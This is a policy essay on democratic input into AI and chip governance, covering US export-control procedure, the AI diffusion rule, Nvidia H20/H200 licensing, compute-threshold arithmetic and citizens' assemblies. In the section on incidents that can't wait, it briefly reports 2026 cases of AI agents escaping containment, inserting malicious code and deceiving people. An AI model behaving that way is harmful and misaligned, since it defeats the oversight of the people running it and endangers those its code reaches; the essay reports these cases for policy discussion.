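The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that controls chip exports, generally does not have to seek public comment on its rules. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, exempts the agency's work under that law from the usual notice-and-comment requirements and from the provisions that let people challenge an agency's decisions in court, with narrow exceptions for penalty proceedings. Another part of the Act requires a comment period when the government identifies emerging technologies to control, but most chip rules are not issued under that part.

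Losing the right to sue matters as much as losing the right to comment, because BIS can then invite comments and ignore them at little legal risk. A company could still claim that a rule violates the Constitution, but it usually couldn't win by showing that BIS overlooked good evidence.

The previous export law had a similar exemption, but it also stated Congress's intent that, where practicable, the agency publish draft rules with a "meaningful opportunity for public comment" before they took effect, according to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*. The 2018 law's section on procedure has no such statement. It does require the president to notify two congressional committees of proposed changes in advance and explain them, so some members of Congress hear about a rule before the public does.

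The government has good reasons to issue export rules quickly and quietly. If it published a draft ban on a chip, Chinese buyers could stock up for months before the ban took effect. Some of the evidence about military uses is classified, and other countries may negotiate harder once they know what Washington is planning. The stockpiling argument applies only to stricter rules, however. When the government wants to allow more sales, waiting for comments would delay the seller but wouldn't help anyone evade a control.

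### The AI diffusion rule

BIS asked for comments on its most ambitious chip rule only after issuing it. The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion came out in the last week of Biden's presidency as an interim final rule, which takes effect first and may change later. It extended controls on advanced chips to most of the world. A small group of close allies could buy freely, most other countries faced limits on how much computing power they could import, and adversaries were still barred from buying. The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some closed AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

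The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies didn't have to comply until May 15, which was also the deadline for comments, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Because buyers had four months' warning, fear of stockpiling is a weak explanation for issuing the rule without taking comments first. The Biden administration could have proposed the rule in January and taken comments before it was finished in May, but it would have left office by then.

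By mid-May, the official record for the Bureau of Industry and Security's (2025) rule showed 67 comments. The rule affected chip buyers in most countries, yet a single factory site in New York had drawn about 19 times as many comments. People can picture a factory near their home more easily than they can follow 41 pages of dense regulations.

Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) recommends keeping the rule and strengthening it to limit China's access to computing power and reduce smuggling. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it had a commercial interest in the rule as well as a view on security. The *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also treats access to advanced AI as a source of strategic advantage. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, had publicly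 attacked the rule the day it appeared.

On May 13, two days before the comment deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The agency said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with countries in the middle group.

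Some comments had probably made the same points, but there is little reason to credit them with the decision. Officials could not have weighed comments they hadn't received, and they announced the opposite of what Anthropic had requested. A new president had taken office, and companies had been pressing their objections outside the comment process since January. Either could have been enough to end the rule.

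### The H20 and the H200

The Trump administration's later decisions on sales of two Nvidia chips to China involved even less public procedure. The chips were the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2023 limits, and the much more powerful H200.

| Date | Decision | How the government made it | Public comment beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Worldwide limits on advanced chips | Interim final rule | None, but BIS invited comments afterwards |
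| April 2025 | Nvidia needs a license to sell the H20 to China | Notice to the company | None |
| May 2025 | BIS drops the worldwide limits | Public announcement | Comment period on the rule still open |
| July–August 2025 | Nvidia may sell the H20, and agrees to pay the government 15% of the revenue | Assurances to the company, then licenses | None |
| December 2025 | Nvidia may sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% for the government | Post by the president on social media | None |
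| January 2026 | BIS considers H200 licenses case by case | Change to the regulations | None |

In nine months the government blocked one chip, allowed it again and then agreed to allow sales of a better one. Polls in 2026 suggest that most Americans wanted tighter limits, but the public had no formal opportunity to object. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump a few days before the July reversal, an opportunity no ordinary commenter had. The meeting may not have changed the president's mind, since trade talks with China were also under way.

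The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and critics argued that the revenue share, a 15% payment in return for a license, amounted to one. In an ordinary rulemaking, somebody would have raised that objection during notice and comment, and the agency would have had to answer it in writing before the rule became final. The agency might have had a good answer, but without that procedure it didn't have to give one.

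A comment period would not have guaranteed Nvidia's customers access to the H200 either, because China later restricted imports of the chip. BIS also decides on individual licenses in private, and the law protects the information in the applications. Even someone who had read every published rule wouldn't know how many chips the US government had allowed a particular Chinese company to buy.

### How far comments reveal influence

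A comment file has the same limits as an open public meeting because participants choose whether to take part. Even if all of the roughly 1,000 commenters on Micron's draft had lived in Onondaga County, they would have made up only about one in 470 residents, and some wrote from other parts of the country. The mixed reactions at the hearings suggest that some supporters of the plant took part, but neither the hearings nor the comments measure the balance of local opinion.

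Campaigns make comment counts even less useful. They can give people a text to sign, as with the 1,600 signatures for a longer comment period in Clay, which show that many people shared one request. But they can also submit comments from invented people. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments in a dispute over internet regulation. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 8.5 million from a campaign funded by broadband companies. There is no sign of anything similar in the Micron or diffusion cases, but no one can rule it out from the number of comments alone.

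A researcher can trace a comment's influence by comparing the draft with the final version and looking for a change that a commenter requested. For example, the draft lacked the material in the PFAS appendix, commenters asked for it, and the final statement included it. This comparison is less conclusive when the agency had to make the change anyway, as with the stormwater plan. It also misses influence before the draft, such as EPA's early reading of three chapters or a design that Micron adjusted because it expected complaints.

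The 2024 exemption illustrates why a match between a comment and a later law does not show that the comment worked. In February 2024, in comments on a Commerce Department draft about reviewing chip subsidies, Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) argued that the subsidies should not automatically trigger NEPA. Eight months later, an exemption for many projects became law, giving the association most of what it wanted. But the exemption came from Congress, not from the agency that had asked for comments, and the Senate had already passed the bill in December 2023, after industry lobbyists had pressed Congress for an exemption.

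## What technical constraints leave for citizens to decide

Citizens can choose a rule about computing power, but its effects depend heavily on chips, algorithms and construction schedules. People can work out some of these effects with simple arithmetic, including whether a model falls under a compute threshold, how soon the threshold will be out of date, and how much AI training a data center can still do after a town limits its power.

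### Whether a model crosses the threshold

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they begin, from its number of parameters (N) and the number of tokens (D), the words and word fragments it learns from:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, explains why training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

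For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.5 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

The result is 63% of the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, so this model would not be legally presumed to pose a systemic risk. The same model would cross the threshold if it were trained on about 24 trillion tokens.

The calculation assumes that the model uses all its parameters on every token. Many models use only some of them at a time, so for those N should count only the active ones. The formula also omits some of the work that long texts require, but the omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> with 4.06 × 10<sup>25</sup> from a detailed calculation, a difference of about 6%.

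The calculation covers only the main phase of training, while the AI Act also counts later phases that improve the model. DeepSeek spent about 20% of its compute for the R1 model on such phases. If the developer here spent the same share, its total would be 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, still under the threshold.

A regulator can check the figure by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods agree to within a factor of two. That is close enough for most models, but twice 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> is above the threshold, so the developer and the regulator could disagree in good faith about this one.

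The European Commission has already changed one compute figure after consulting the public. Its working paper suggested 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, a category with lighter duties than systemic risk, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The final guidelines use 10<sup>23</sup>, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the guidelines that the change affects, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training took 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, which is over the first figure and under the second. The timing doesn't prove that public comments persuaded the Commission, but the change shows that such figures can be revised.

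### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years

compute needed = starting compute ÷ r<sup>t</sup>

Suppose r, the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year, is 3. A capability that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, California's threshold, would take 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 9, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, two years later. About a month after that, it would fall below the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. This assumes that the rate stays constant and that the developer has access to the improvements.

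Nobody knows the rate well. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which makes r about 2.8. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated r at about 3 from the falling price of running openly available models, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho compares several estimates, including a main result of 6 from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). His best guess is 10, and he thinks there is an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The highest estimate here, about 60, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by MIRI, a research institute whose staff have proposed banning the largest training runs.

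| Estimate | Yearly reduction (r) | What took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes, two years later | Time to fall from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 study | 2.8 | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 27 months |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 25 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main result | 6 | 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10 | 10<sup>24</sup> | 12 months |
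| MIRI | 60 | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 study covered only the main phase of training, for example, while MIRI looked at how soon later models matched an earlier score with less compute. Data are also scarce because many developers don't publish their training compute. Ho compares Grok 4 and GPT-5, which were released about a month apart and performed similarly, although GPT-5 used roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, compute would fall by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, a figure Ho reasonably dismisses.

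Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some improvements save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Its experiments used at most about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, one ten-millionth of the EU threshold, so the savings at the sizes regulators care about are largely an extrapolation.

Even with better measurements, a regulator could not know which way to move the threshold without first deciding its purpose. A threshold meant to cover every model with a given capability has to fall as algorithms improve, while one meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise as the largest training runs grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts that growth at about fivefold a year. With r at 3, a threshold that starts at 10<sup>25</sup> would have to fall to 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> after two years for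 the first purpose or rise to 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> for the second, so two regulators who agreed on every fact could set thresholds that differ by a factor of 225.

Erben and colleagues prefer to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10<sup>26</sup> because they worry that regulators couldn't assess every model above 10<sup>25</sup>. That's a practical argument, but a government could also hire more assessors, and whether to pay for them is a political choice.

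The AI Act already requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary. Under *Article 51* (European Commission), the Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. According to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), an internal note listed a threshold review among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, however, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and governments wanted one and tens of models would soon pass the current threshold.

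Regular reviews by a technical body are one remedy, and Erben and colleagues suggest two a year. This would keep the error manageable if progress is slow. Over six months, the compute needed for a capability would fall by a factor of 1.7 at the lowest rate in the table, but by nearly 8 at the highest. The European Parliament and the member states' governments also have three months to object to a change, so half the time between reviews could pass before a new figure took effect.

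### What a 25 MW cap still allows

Several Ohio towns voted in November 2026 to ban data centers above 25 MW. A data center that just meets the limit could hold a large number of chips of the class of Nvidia's H100:

25,000 kW ÷ 1.5 kW per chip ≈ 16,700 chips

16,700 chips × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second ≈ 6.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second

6.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> × 7.8 million seconds (90 days) ≈ 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

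This is five times the EU threshold, which the data center would pass after about 17 days. The result depends on these assumptions:

- The cap covers all the power the building draws. The 1.5 kW is each chip's share of that, including its server, networking and cooling. The chip itself needs about 0.7 kW.
- An H100 can theoretically do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second in the number format that developers commonly use for training. The calculation takes 40% of that as useful work, and Erben and colleagues report a usual range of 20% to 60%.
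- Every chip works on the same training run for 90 days without interruption. Large runs usually last two to four months.

The assumed speed is close to one calculated from PPC Land's figures for another of the Commission's examples. That example took 370,000 chip-hours on H100s and 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or 4.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second for each chip.

The conclusion also holds under much less favorable assumptions. If the chips did half as much useful work and each needed twice the power, the total would still be 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The stricter 10 MW caps in two Kansas towns would allow about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> under the original assumptions. To keep a 90-day run under the EU threshold, a town would have to cap power below about 5 MW, and lower for newer chips that do more work per watt.

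At 25 MW, a training run would need about 174 days to pass California's higher threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A developer could try to save time by linking several small data centers, but connections between distant chips are slow. The largest decentralized training run so far reached about 0.1% of the scale of the leading models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

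A cap adopted because of concerns about power supply therefore does not prevent training above the EU threshold. Most campaigners never claimed it would. They were worried about noise, water and bills, which a power cap can reduce. But voters who hoped to slow AI would need a different rule. The cap would restrict the use of finished models even less. *The Closing Window* points out that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run.

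### Factories that outlast the decision

Micron's four fabs near Syracuse will take about 16 years to build. People discussing such a project at the start must rely on demand forecasts that the company may revise several times before the last fab opens. An assembly also cannot decide that the country should soon make its own advanced chips, because the essential EUV machines come only from ASML, and *The Closing Window* adds that new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

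Citizens can still decide questions such as whether the public should pay for a fab at all, how much farmland or wetland it may use, and what the company owes in return. An assembly could attach its conditions to stages of the project, so that the government pays part of the subsidy when each fab opens, but only if the company has met its targets for jobs and pollution. This would give the public some power after construction begins, when it would otherwise have little.

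A standing assembly could check whether the company had met the conditions. The German-speaking region of Belgium has had a permanent citizens' council with rotating members since 2019. This arrangement suits a 16-year project because the institution can keep track of what the company promised, even though no member serves for the whole period. A standing assembly costs more than a one-off assembly, and a company would have years to get to know the members, so short terms and public records of meetings would be sensible.

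### Evidence that citizens can't see

An export control may depend partly on classified evidence, such as intelligence that a Chinese company passes chips to the military. A government can't share that evidence with a hundred people chosen by lottery without risking its sources.

Citizens can consider many questions about exports without secret information. In January 2026 the US government attached conditions to selling certain chips to China. Astral Codex Ten reports that chipmakers must verify who their customers are, and that an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the makers claim. An assembly could use public documents to debate whether those conditions are strict enough. It could also say how much lost trade it would accept to slow a rival's progress, a question that intelligence reports can't settle.

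Where the secrets do matter, a few members could obtain security clearance and examine the evidence for the rest. Jurors in American criminal trials may already see classified evidence without clearance, although the judge can first replace sensitive parts with summaries.

Vetting citizens for a security-cleared panel takes time and tends to exclude people with close ties abroad, including some of those most affected by trade with China. Officials would still select the evidence. Members couldn't explain their conclusion to the public, so the public would have to trust them much as it now has to trust the officials.

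Giving the cleared panel a narrow job would leave it less room to substitute its own preferences for the public's. Suppose a public assembly recommended refusing a license if there was more than a one in five chance that the chips would reach a military laboratory. The panel would then report only whether the evidence put the chance above that threshold. The public could debate the threshold without seeing any secrets.

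### Projects that can move

Applied Digital turned from Fargo to Harwood when it disliked Fargo's fees, and other developers can also respond to local limits by building elsewhere. A town that refuses a data center avoids the noise and the use of its land, but AI still reaches it because residents can use models trained anywhere.

Neighboring counties could reduce this problem by convening one assembly and adopting the same conditions, so that a developer couldn't play them off against each other. The agreement would need to cover a fairly large area. Even then, a developer could leave the region, and some counties would be tempted to abandon the agreement for the tax revenue.

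Rules that apply to a market are harder to escape than rules that apply to a site. The AI Act's duties cover models that companies offer in the EU, wherever they trained them, so a developer cannot avoid those duties by moving a training run from France to Texas. It would have to stay out of the European market, and a large company would lose many customers by doing so. An assembly should therefore advise whoever controls access to a market if it wants to influence how companies develop AI, and whoever controls the land if it wants to protect an aquifer.

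### Incidents that can't wait

The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has pointed to cases in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them, inserted malicious code and deceived people (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Such an incident may require a response within days, while citizens' assemblies take 17 weeks on average. Even a standing assembly would struggle to gather its members, brief them and reach a decision in time.

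Xiyue gives the usual reply, that citizens should set limits beforehand on what officials may do. The EU has an official version of this, with powers that legislators debated years before anyone used them. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission has been able since August 2, 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

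Astral Codex Ten reports that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Claude Fable model over fears of hacking and terrorism, then allowed it back after the company promised to add safeguards. The ban may have been justified, but the government acted before it had settled the rules, so the public had no agreed standard for judging it.

An assembly could recommend rules for emergency shutdowns in advance. For example, it could recommend that officials may shut down a data center's AI systems for up to 72 hours if they have evidence of continuing harm, that a judge must approve anything longer, and that officials must publish their reasons within a month. Members would have to decide how much disruption they would accept on weak evidence, and whether hospitals or emergency services that depended on those systems should get an exception. They could do this without predicting the exact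 incident.

Rules set in advance don't guarantee a fast response. Uuk reports criticism that the EU's enforcement is slow and has limited resources. If an agency has too few technical staff, better rules from citizens won't make it respond faster.

### A remit for an assembly on compute thresholds

Suppose a national government wants advice on which AI models developers must test for serious risks and report to a regulator. It could ask an assembly, "Which models should these duties cover, and which mistakes should we be most careful to avoid?" A technical body would work alongside the assembly, publish its estimates with their uncertainty, and set the exact threshold afterwards.

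| Subject | What the assembly decides | What the technical body works out |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Whether to cover every model with a given capability or only the most advanced ones | Where each purpose would put the threshold in one and two years |
| Risk and burden | How many harmless models it would have developers test to catch one dangerous model | How many models each threshold would add, how many may be dangerous, and what testing costs |
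| Doubtful cases | Who gets the benefit of the doubt when two estimates disagree | How to count operations, and how large the error usually is |
| Updates | How far the number may move before citizens must look at it again | A new number every six months, with reasons |

The assembly should also be free to reject compute thresholds altogether. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes an objection from Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who argues that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work. If the organizers ruled out that answer, they would repeat the mistake made with the Brussels jury, whose members couldn't properly discuss whether AI should ration electricity at all.

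As an invented example of the second row, suppose that lowering the threshold from 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would require developers to test 50 more models, and that the technical body expects one of them to be dangerous. If the tests reliably find the danger, developers would test 49 harmless models to catch one dangerous one. The technical body should choose 10<sup>25</sup> if the assembly said it would accept up to 100 needless tests, but keep 10<sup>26</sup> if the assembly's limit was 20.

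When a technical estimate is uncertain, using it requires a value judgment. A technical body that is open about its uncertainty might say that between 1 in 20 and 1 in 200 of the added models would be dangerous. Catching one would then take between 19 and 199 needless tests, so a limit of 100 no longer settles whether to test the added models. Someone has to decide whether to plan for the worse end of the range or the middle. Experts often make this choice without mentioning it, by reporting a single best guess. The assembly should make the choice openly, because it depends on how cautious people want to be.

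The doubtful cases raise more than technical questions. The model at 6.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could be above 10<sup>25</sup> if the estimate were too low by a factor of two. Using the higher estimate would burden some developers who are under the threshold, while using the lower one would excuse some who are over it. The assembly might presume the higher figure unless the developer opened its records, because the developer is best able to reduce the uncertainty.

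Deciding what counts as training raises a similar problem. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to a released model's parameters, with specific exceptions. A broad definition is harder to evade but requires more record-keeping. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing thresholds impose no duties based on the compute used to run a model, although running it for longer can make it more capable. Engineers can say whether a regulator could measure that compute, but the assembly should decide whether measuring it would intrude too far on customers' privacy.

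An outright ban on large training runs would need a separate session, since it would restrict developers much more than testing does. *How to Catch a GPU* compares four proposed international agreements that would prohibit training above limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. The 25 MW data center in the earlier calculation would reach the lowest limit in less than two days and the highest in nearly five years. Before choosing among the proposals, members would need to hear what each one's supporters fear from models just above its limit, and what useful models the lower limits would rule out.

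The remit should also specify when the question goes back to citizens. The technical body could adjust the threshold on its own as long as the set of covered models stayed roughly what the assembly had intended. It would have to reconvene the assembly if the number of covered models more than doubled, or if a model below the threshold caused serious harm.
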